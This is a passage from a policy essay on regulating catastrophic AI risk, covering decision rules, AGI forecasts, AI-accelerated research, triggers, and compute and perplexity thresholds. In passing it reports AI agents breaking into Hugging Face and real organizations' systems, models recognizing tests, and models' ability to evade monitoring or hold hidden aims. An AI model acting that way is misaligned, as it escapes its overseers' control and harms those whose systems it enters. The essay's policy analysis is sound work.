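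Cass Sunstein, the Harvard law professor who under President Obama ran the White House office that reviews federal rules, has long made the complaint about danger on both sides, but he defends a narrower kind of precaution. In his 2021 book *Averting Catastrophe*, he argues that maximin can be reasonable when the worst case is catastrophic, when officials cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, and when avoiding the worst case does not require giving up too much or create a comparable danger. The heart drug fails the second condition because experts do have a probability for it, which hardly anyone would say of superintelligence.

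The condition that a precaution must not sacrifice too much decides most practical cases. Requiring incident reports and tests of new models meets it easily. Whether a ban on superintelligence meets it depends on what superintelligence would have brought, and the ban's supporters and opponents disagree about that. Someone who expects superintelligence to end most disease will think that a ban also has a catastrophic worst case.

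Tokson applies maximin to AI and concludes that governments should regulate now. He called California's SB 1047, then awaiting the governor's decision, a small step in the right direction. But SB 1047 would have left open the possibility that a developer builds an uncontrollable system, so its worst case was as bad as the worst case with no law. Taken literally, maximin supports either the strictest measure that would work or no particular measure. Tokson seems to want a law that makes the worst case less likely. That is a sensible aim, and it is easier for officials to apply than benefit-cost analysis because they need only judge which of two policies leaves the smaller risk. However, that judgment doesn't establish how great a burden the reduction in risk would justify.

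### Policies that hold up across many futures

Researchers at RAND developed robust decision making, a method that evaluates policies before considering probabilities. Analysts simulate a proposed policy in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, identify the conditions under which it fails badly, change it to remove the worst failures, and repeat. Officials then receive a short list of policies and the conditions under which each would fail. American water planners have used the method for the Colorado River, where nobody can predict how much rain will fall in 2060.

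Someone still has to judge whether the bad conditions are likely enough to matter, which takes a rough sense of probability. Judging whether the chance of having a year's warning before a dangerous AI model is more or less than one in ten is easier than estimating the chance of extinction. The method also needs a way to predict a policy's outcomes. Hydrologists have models that do this for rivers, but AI analysts would have to rely on rough scenarios, and the results would leave out any failure that none of them had imagined.

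Narayanan and Kapoor end their essay on the probabilities with a related rule: governments should adopt policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and that help on balance "even if the risk is negligible". The second condition is strict enough to exclude fire insurance, which is a waste of money for someone whose house will never burn, though most people are right to buy it. Policies with other uses, such as better hospital security, can meet the condition. A test for whether a model would resist shutdown has few other uses, so the rule might exclude it even though it costs very little.

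### One table and several answers

The choice of decision rule can matter as much as the facts. The losses in the table below are invented and on an arbitrary scale. "Dangerous" means AI will cause a catastrophe unless the government prevents it. Regret is how much more a policy loses than the best policy would have lost in the same case.

| Policy | Loss if AI is dangerous | Loss if AI is safe | Worst loss | Greatest regret |
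|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 20 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Build capacity | 40 | 2 | 40 | 20 |
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 | 100 | 80 |

An official who follows maximin chooses the ban because it has the smallest worst-case loss, 30. One who minimizes the largest possible regret chooses capacity. If AI proves dangerous, capacity loses 20 more than a ban would have, and if AI proves safe, it wastes only 2. A ban would waste 30 if AI proved safe.

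An official willing to use a probability multiplies each loss by its chance. If *p* is the chance that AI is dangerous, the expected losses are 30 − 10*p* for the ban, 2 + 38*p* for building capacity and 100*p* for doing nothing. Doing nothing is best when *p* is below about 3%, building capacity from there up to about 58%, and the ban above that. On these figures, much of the disagreement over probabilities would not affect the decision. Hubinger, with his 10%, and the median AI researcher, with 5%, should both want to build capacity, while Yampolskiy should want a ban.

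The best option depends on the assumed losses, so the table is not a general argument for capacity. Suppose an official thinks extinction is far worse than the table assumes and multiplies every loss in the dangerous column by 100. Doing nothing is then best only when *p* is below about 0.03%, and the ban is best whenever *p* exceeds about 1.4%. The ban is therefore best at the median AI researcher's estimate, and capacity is best at the superforecasters' 0.38%. Two officials with the same probability can still choose different policies because they value survival differently.

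The regret result is just as fragile. Capacity wins by that rule because it loses only 40 if AI is dangerous, which assumes that officials would notice the danger and act in time. If they acted late and capacity lost more than 50, its regret would exceed 30 and the ban would win. Winter and Bullock's plan is open to the same doubt about whether officials would act in time.

Another defect of minimizing regret is that adding a policy the official would reject can change her choice among the others. A fourth policy, such as destroying every advanced AI chip in the country, might lose 5 if AI is dangerous and 60 if it is safe. She would reject it because its greatest regret is 60. But including it lowers the smallest possible loss if AI is dangerous from 20 to 5, which raises capacity's greatest regret to 35 and leaves the ban's at 30. To minimize regret, she would now have to switch from capacity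 to the ban. An adviser who wanted a particular answer could get it by adding extreme proposals to the list.

The ban's estimated loss of 20 if AI is dangerous rests on the optimistic assumption that a ban mostly works. If developers moved abroad and carried on, the loss might be 60. The ban would then be worse than capacity whether AI was dangerous or safe, so no probability of danger would justify choosing it.

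## How to make rules when nobody knows when the danger will arrive

Regulatory capacity is useful only if officials have it before the danger arrives. A government with 24 years to prepare can hire slowly and learn from other countries' mistakes, but one with three years may already be late. Forecasts by well-informed people support both timelines.

### The forecasts and what they refer to

The longer forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which surveyed a panel in April and May 2026. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) strictly, as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of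 the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

The experts also gave a 25% chance that AGI arrives by 2039 and a 75% chance that it arrives by 2065, assuming it arrives this century. People who quote these dates often leave out that assumption. Including the one-in-five chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century moves the year with an even chance of arrival to about 2057, by rough interpolation.

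Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI in two to three years. Earlier in 2026 he said three to five. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and proposes testing for it by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can work out general relativity. Hassabis opposes writing rules before people understand the technology better, because "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation", but his forecast leaves two to three years to gain that understanding before AGI arrives.

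His co-founder Shane Legg uses a lower bar. Legg's "minimal AGI" can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, and he expects full AGI three to six years after it, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. In November 2026 he provisionally raised the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 to 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) forecasts something narrower, an "Automated Coder", which is an AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it.

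The definitions explain some of the gap between Hassabis and the panel, since a system could pass his test and still cost too much to pass theirs, but they probably don't explain 20 years of it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Developments the leaders expected in six months tended to take six to 18. If Hassabis is wrong by the same factor, his forecast of two to three years becomes two to nine.

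The panel's own survey contains an example of this. The institute asked experts to forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, the evaluation group METR had already measured Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours. But underestimating progress on software tasks for a year and a half doesn't show that experts also underestimate progress toward AGI, which may depend on abilities that improve less steadily.

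Individual forecasters also change their minds faster than legislatures can act. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved their AGI forecasts later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. A legislator who began drafting a bill in early 2025 based on their forecasts would have had to rethink its urgency twice before it took effect.

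### How much AI is speeding up its own development

Evidence that AI has begun to accelerate AI research is probably more useful to a regulator than another guess at when the danger will arrive. The best evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they used to. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and AI use.

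Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's index of test scores, the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the current speedup, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people. However, Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

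Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The result surprised some people who follow the subject closely. For example, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

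Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) how much AI must be helping individual researchers. A model's ability depends on how much computing is used in training and how efficiently the training methods use it. If computing grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and computing for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so doubling the pace of discovery takes four times the labor and tripling it takes nine. After allowing for good ideas getting harder to find, she arrives at about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

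She adds that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, which assumes that the gains keep compounding. If experiments matter more than labor, each further gain requires a much larger increase in AI labor, and progress could level off while computing catches up. Even if the current pace merely continues, a rule that takes three years to write will apply to models that would have taken about six years to arrive at the earlier pace.

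### Why an AGI date is not a danger date

An existential threat could arrive before any of these milestones. A model that could guide someone through making a pandemic virus wouldn't need to be good at accounting or law. The panel's definition of AGI also excludes any system that is not on sale, so an internal research model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face break-in could become dangerous well before the definition was met.

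The threat could also come much later, or never. An AI system that did every office job would endanger humanity only if it had destructive aims or a destructive user, and if security, human oversight and other people's AI all failed to stop it. Someone can accept Hassabis's forecast and still expect those defenses to work. An AGI forecast therefore gives regulators only a rough estimate of when the danger will arrive.

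### How long a rule takes

A rule's lead time runs from a government's decision to seek it until officials can enforce it. During that time, the legislature has to pass a law, an agency has to hire people and write detailed rules, and the rules may have to survive a court challenge.

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no separate rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and legislators added such rules during the negotiations. The Act became law in August 2024, but the Commission could not enforce those rules until August 2026, more than five years after the proposal and nearly four years after ChatGPT appeared.

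American states have moved faster, partly because their laws are less demanding. Neither New York's RAISE Act nor California's SB 53 lets officials stop a model. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, 22 months after legislators introduced it in March 2025. SB 53 took effect 23 months after legislators introduced SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed.

Federal agencies can be slow even when the rule is simple. The Commerce Department took more than ten months to propose the reporting rule that President Biden's 2023 order called for, and had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order. Courts can also block a finalized rule. The Environmental Protection Agency proposed limits on carbon emissions from power plants in June 2014 and finalized them in August 2015. The Supreme Court suspended them six months later, and they never took effect.

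Frightened governments act much faster. President Bush signed the Patriot Act 45 days after the September 11, 2001 attacks, and Britain's Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in less than a week in March 2020. But these laws mostly gave new powers to police, ministers and health services that already existed. A government can't create a team of experienced AI testers just by passing a law, so Winter and Bullock want to build one in advance.

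### The chance that the danger arrives before the rule

A simple model shows how much lead time matters. Suppose that in each year the danger has the same chance of arriving, if it hasn't arrived already. Let *h* be the rate at which it arrives and *L* the lead time in years. The chance that the danger arrives before the rule is then

1 − exp(−*hL*).

If the danger has an even chance of arriving within *m* years, *h* is about 0.693 ÷ *m*. A median of three years roughly matches Hassabis's forecast for AGI, and a median of 24 years roughly matches the expert panel's.

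| Lead time | Danger first, median arrival 3 years | Danger first, median arrival 24 years |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | 50% | 8% |
| Six months | 11% | 1% |

An official who thinks the two forecasts equally likely would put the chance of being too late at 29% with the long lead time and 6% with the short one. The shorter lead time helps under both forecasts, so she can see its value without deciding which is right. The choice of forecast matters more when she decides how much to give up for it, because the shorter lead time lowers the chance of being late by 39 percentage points under one forecast and seven under the other.

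The six-month figures assume that preparation is already complete. Recruiting staff and drafting the rule might take two years, and bringing it into force another six months. In that case, a government that starts today and wants the rule as soon as possible would have a 44% chance of being late on the short forecast, compared with 50% if it did not prepare. The gain is much larger for a government that prepares now but waits for evidence before imposing the rule, because it would then need six months instead of three years once the evidence appears.

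The model's other assumptions are crude too. A constant rate with a median of 24 years implies a 25% chance of arrival by 2036, but the panel put that chance at 2039. The model therefore probably overstates the chance of danger in the next few years for anyone who shares the panel's view. It treats the danger as one event with a date, which doesn't fit a slow erosion of institutions. It also assumes that the rule works once it is in force and that passing it doesn't affect when the danger arrives, though developers might rush to train an AI system before the rule takes effect. Both medians refer to AGI, so the danger could come sooner or later than either.

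### Triggers and standby powers

Legislatures can shorten the lead time for a strict rule by passing it before they need it and specifying a trigger, an observable event that brings it into force. For example, Congress could pass a licensing law that takes effect once AI has doubled the pace of AI research at any company. Legislators could then debate the law calmly and would not have to assemble a majority during an emergency.

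Anthropic's voluntary safety policy contains almost exactly this threshold, and the case shows how people can notice a trigger too late. The company says AI will have "dramatically accelerated" progress when capabilities improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research, if automation is a plausible cause. In its public risk report in August 2026, the company said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version expressed less certainty and gave a central estimate of just under two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that the company had already crossed it.

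METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company whose obligations depend on whether a figure is 1.97 or 2 has an interest in the answer. A legislature could have an outside body do the measuring, set the trigger well below the level it fears, and apply the rule whenever the developer can't show that it is still below the line. Even then, a trigger based on research speed would miss a model that was dangerous because of its knowledge of virology. Measurements of research capabilities may also be unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

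A legislature can grant a standby power in advance, which an official can use when they judge it necessary instead of waiting for a fixed event. The power can therefore cover dangers that nobody foresaw. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 shows how quickly an existing power can work. But the official may hesitate if the evidence is incomplete and a mistaken halt would cost a company billions.

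Courts may also rule that an emergency power does not cover what an agency uses it to do. In November 2021 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration used an emergency power from a 1970 law to require large employers to have their workers vaccinated against Covid or regularly tested. The Supreme Court blocked the requirement ten weeks later, because the law did not clearly authorize such a broad public health measure. A legislature that wants an agency to be able to stop a training run should therefore say so in the statute.

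### Sunset clauses, adjustable thresholds and staged duties

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. This protects against rules that turn out to be mistakes, because opponents don't need a majority to get rid of them. But it can also end a rule that almost everyone wants to keep. In July 2023, the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend an antiterrorism program for plants that held dangerous chemicals. One senator's objection blocked quick passage in the Senate, and the program expired that week.

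Sunset clauses fit poorly with a danger that may be decades away. If the median arrival is 24 years off, then under the model above there is an 87% chance that the danger has not arrived when a five-year law expires. Legislators who have seen five uneventful years may conclude that the law was unnecessary. A review clause avoids an accidental lapse because the law stays in force during the evaluation. But reviews can be slow, and legislators can ignore them. The AI Act requires the Commission's first full evaluation by August 2029, about when the period in Hassabis's forecast ends.

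The legislature can also let an agency adjust the law's thresholds. The European Commission may change the AI Act's training-compute threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations on its own, unless the European Parliament or the member states object within a few months. This is much faster than passing a new law, but it only helps if the agency uses the power. American banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000 since the early 1970s. The Treasury could change that figure but left it alone for more than half a century, while inflation extended the rule to transactions of ever smaller real value. A compute threshold that was never updated would probably cover too little instead, because more efficient training would let dangerous models stay below it.

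Finally, a law can introduce its duties in stages, starting with light ones, so that companies and officials have time to learn. The AI Act does this by calendar date, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses by up to 16 months, partly because the technical standards were not ready. The dates also don't depend on what models can do, so if capabilities jump in the first year, developers still have only the light duties. A legislature could tie the stages to capabilities instead, but then somebody has to notice each new capability in time, as with any trigger.

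A well-designed law would combine several of these devices. It could set a low trigger for licensing, include a standby power in case the trigger misses the danger, and apply a sunset only to duties whose loss would do little harm. The agency would still need staff and money every year, which no clause can guarantee.

### Gradual adoption and learning from harm

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) argues that society should start slowly when adopting a promising technology that may turn out to be harmful. In its model, each industry chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster but may cause a disaster. If the disaster comes, some industries that use the new technology will be unable to switch back. Every year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. The least vulnerable industries should therefore adopt first, and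 the others should follow as confidence in the new technology grows.

In their numerical example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20%. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half the industries using the technology then cannot switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one still lies ahead falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The best path takes about 40 years to reach full adoption if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

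In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly. They assume that the damage grows with the technology's power, so faster improvement makes a disaster worse. Faster improvement also makes the long-run benefits so large that a short delay hardly reduces them. Companies left to themselves adopt too early because other people bear part of the damage. Regulators could correct this with taxes that differ by industry, or with a kind of staged duty that keeps the technology out of the most vulnerable industries until a set date.

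The argument assumes that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, considers the case where people learn only through use. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods but has a 30% chance of also causing harm of 4 in each. Full use in the first period then has an expected value of −0.2. If use reveals the harm and society can stop, the second period is worth 0.7, so immediate full adoption gains 0.5 overall. If society cannot stop, the second period is also worth −0.2, and immediate full adoption loses 0.4 overall. Faster adoption can therefore be the more careful policy, especially when it is reversible. Gans finds that some early use can be worthwhile even when adoption is irreversible, if the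 harm is unlikely enough.

Learning through use is little help if the first serious harm is extinction. Quiet years are also less reassuring than in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, which gives a hidden disaster the same chance of appearing every year. If only much more capable systems could end human control, regulators would learn little about that danger from ten safe years with weaker ones. Acemoglu and Lensman measure damage in lost output and acknowledge that this may not suit existential risk.

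Spreading AI slowly across industries would do little about a system that escapes from the laboratory that built it. Even a ban on AI in every hospital and bank would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. To reduce that danger, governments would have to slow the development of more capable models, and the delay would be useful only if researchers spent it finding out whether those models were safe. Near misses can help researchers do this. OpenAI learned something about its agents from the break-in, which did tolerable harm. A regulator that could examine such incidents promptly could learn from them without waiting for a disaster.

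## Whether the law can define and detect a dangerous system

A ban, license or trigger can cover only the systems the law describes. Legislators can describe a system by its capabilities, which make it dangerous but are hard to state precisely. They can instead use the amount of computation that went into training it, which is easy to count but only loosely related to danger.

### What the ban's definition would cover

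Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act defines superintelligence mainly by a system's abilities. A system qualifies if it "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

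Matching people across "a broad range" of tasks is a low bar for superintelligence. Another bill, introduced in the Senate in 2025, uses "AGI" for systems with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. A system could therefore be a superintelligence under one bill without being AGI under the other. Hawley and Blumenthal's evaluation bill focuses instead on whether a system can operate autonomously for long periods, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*.

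Suppose a prosecutor applies the ban's definition to Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. The result depends on which people she compares it with and on which tasks. She could use MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Its creators estimated that specialists would get about 90% of the questions right, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, according to Understanding AI. By that standard, GPT-4.1, which is now well out of date, already matched human performance across a broad range of domains, and Mythos 5.2 surely does too.

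Anthropic's lawyers would answer that taking exams is a small part of human thinking. They could point to METR's finding that the most important parts of training still depended on people, and to reviewers' rejection of papers by AI agents. If the standard is a competent professional doing a whole job, Mythos 5.2 probably falls short in many occupations. The definition fits both readings. If exam performance is enough, the model is permanently illegal and the government may supervise its destruction, but if the standard is a whole job, this part of the ban does not apply to it.

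There is no good evidence that Mythos 5.2 could disempower humanity. But officials could not test for that ability directly, because a complete demonstration would be the catastrophe itself. They would have to infer it from narrower skills such as hacking, deception and acquiring money, and the definition does not specify how much of each is enough.

### The precursor traits and Reason's criticism

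The bill's list of precursor traits would decide more cases than its definition of superintelligence. Reason reports that the bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six, including the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development and the capacity to get around restrictions to hack into computers.

Mythos 5.2 very likely has both of those traits. The figures on automated research at Anthropic suggest that it has the first. Reason accepts that whether doubling the pace of progress counts as "great" acceleration is debatable, but notes that "automate" has no such qualifier. The evidence for the second trait, hacking, is that earlier Claude models broke into real organizations' systems. One trait is enough, so the other four would not change the result.

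Reason objects that the bill would punish people for what a system might do rather than for any harm it has done. This objection is weak on its own, because legislatures often ban dangerous things before anyone misuses them. American law makes it a crime to possess the smallpox virus without authorization, even if nobody releases it.

The objection is stronger against this bill than against a law on smallpox, because a laboratory can test whether a sample is smallpox, but an engineer cannot check whether a characteristic "could lead to" superintelligence. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that depended on whether a crime posed a "serious potential risk" of injury, because the phrase was too vague to tell people what it covered. A defendant could make the same argument against this bill. Courts might uphold the bill by treating the six traits as a complete list,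 but they would still have to decide what "greatly" means.

The best reply to Reason is that the sponsors want to cover today's models, because a definition that exempted them would not apply until a more dangerous generation existed. This fits the sponsors' fears but is hard to reconcile with their description of the bill. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced AI. If current frontier models have the prohibited traits, they would stay illegal after the pause ended.

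Under the sponsors' outline, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to keep a model by removing the forbidden trait. That could work for some abilities, but a model that helps programmers find and repair security flaws has much of the knowledge needed to exploit them. Reason is therefore largely right about the text. The sponsors could fix the problem by moving existing models into the temporary part of the bill, where a regulator could later readmit them.

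### Counting the operations used in training

A compute threshold avoids most of these arguments. Before a training run begins, the developer knows roughly how many arithmetic operations it will take, and an inspector can check the figure against the number of chips and how long they ran.

Crossing the line has different consequences in different laws. In the European Union, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its developer can argue that it doesn't. The European Commission can also designate a model below the line as posing systemic risk, based on its test results, number of business users and other evidence. California uses 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Sanders–Casar pause would apply at 10^25 whatever the developer's size.

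Engineers estimate the total with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the words or word pieces it trains on. For each token, the model needs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters in its largest version and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

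6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

The model's training compute is nearly four times the European threshold but less than half of California's, so the European Union presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, while California does not count it as a frontier model.

### What a compute threshold misses

Better training methods let developers build an equally capable model with fewer operations. The base model behind DeepSeek's leading reasoning model uses about 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula puts its training at about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a third of the European threshold.

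The gap widens every year. If training methods become 2.5 times more efficient each year, as Bengio and colleagues estimated, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today will take only about 6.4 × 10^23 in three years. A legislature could keep lowering the threshold, but the threshold would then cover more and more weak models that developers had trained inefficiently.

The thresholds also do not count computation used after training. A reasoning model works through a problem before it answers, and often does better when it works longer. A user can also run many copies at once and combine their work. Both methods can make a system more capable without adding to the total the law counts. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over the last two years it studied as over the previous two. Growth sped up at roughly the time reasoning models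 appeared and leading laboratories began to put more effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds.

Finally, a small model can be trained on a large one's answers, which is called distillation. In 2025 DeepSeek trained several existing small models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its large reasoning model. One with 32 billion parameters outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests. Even if the examples averaged 10,000 tokens each, this extra training took only about 1.5 × 10^21 operations, or about 1/6,500 of the European threshold. The AI Act's preamble also counts the computation used to generate such examples, but that is tiny compared with the computation used to train the large model.

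Compute is still a reasonable way to decide which developers must report to an authority and let it examine their models. But it is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, so the European Union is wise to let the Commission consider other criteria as well.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits based on a different measure, perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). He also published OpenAI's own scores going back to GPT-3.5. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, took up the idea on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI to keep getting smarter, but with limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

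*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes the two principles behind these limits. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a laboratory would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman did not propose a figure for it or say who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. A legislature would have to settle these points before the idea could become law.

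Perplexity is calculated from the probabilities a model gives to the words that actually come next. Suppose a model is given "The nurse took his" and has to predict the next three words one at a time. The words turn out to be "temperature every hour", and the model had given them probabilities of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/2. Multiplying these gives 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. This means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called loss.

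A limit on perplexity would still apply if a developer found a way to reach the same score with a tenth of the computation, whereas a compute threshold could miss that model. Perplexity also keeps falling as models improve, while many exams become useless once models reach the top scores. Understanding AI notes that nobody can honestly score much above 93% on MMLU, because about 6.5% of its questions contain errors.

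Comparing models from different companies is harder. Suppose a second model splits the same three words into six pieces and gives the whole phrase the same probability, 1/64. Its perplexity per piece is the sixth root of 64, which is 2, so it looks much better than the first model even though both predict the phrase equally well. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists this among the obvious problems, along with differences in training data. An authority could mostly solve it by scoring every model per character on the same secret text.

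A regulator that measured perplexity would still need to know which score is dangerous. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Perplexity might therefore show that a new model is generally stronger, but not that it has learned to design a virus.

### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's openness, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but he thinks loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

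One problem with a limit on loss is that it covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning comes later and can make a model much more capable. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on an overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, against o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

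Kaplan also thinks companies could easily game the measure, because some changes to training worsen the score without weakening the model. His last objection is that a limit covering only pretraining would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models with aims their developers never intended. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practice, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Anthropic also worries that laboratories held at a limit could spend the time finding better ways to train.

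A cap could at most roughly halve the pace of progress, if leading closed models behave like the open-weight models studied in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. In that paper, Ivanov examined 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal perplexity, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. Ivanov is unsure that closed models follow the same pattern, especially if a cap pushed companies to improve models in other ways.

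OpenAI's history suggests a smaller effect. Mowshowitz points out that the company's published scores show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A cap set at GPT-4's level in 2023 would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025. Pretraining has improved quickly again since then, so a cap would probably do more now, but a cap alone slows progress only weakly.

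Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss: the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Measuring the finished model would answer his objections about reinforcement learning, but it would bring back the problem of tests becoming too easy for newer models. The ability to evade monitoring is closest to what people fear about loss of control. It is also the hardest of the three to measure, because a test might not detect it in a model that was good at it.

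### How far to trust a company's evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which is similar to a safety case, is the best public attempt to show that leading models are safe. The company argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe hidden aims that affect their behavior everywhere. It considers its safeguards "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if the models did have such aims. It also acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

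According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed that a gap in one of its safety filters had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Its best task-based tests of automated research were no longer informative because its models had reached the top of the scale.

In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, but it removed nothing. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July. It based that view mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on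 the company's safeguards or training.

They also called the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed. After seeing examples that appeared only in the internal version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A regulator who had read only the public version would have been too confident in that monitoring.

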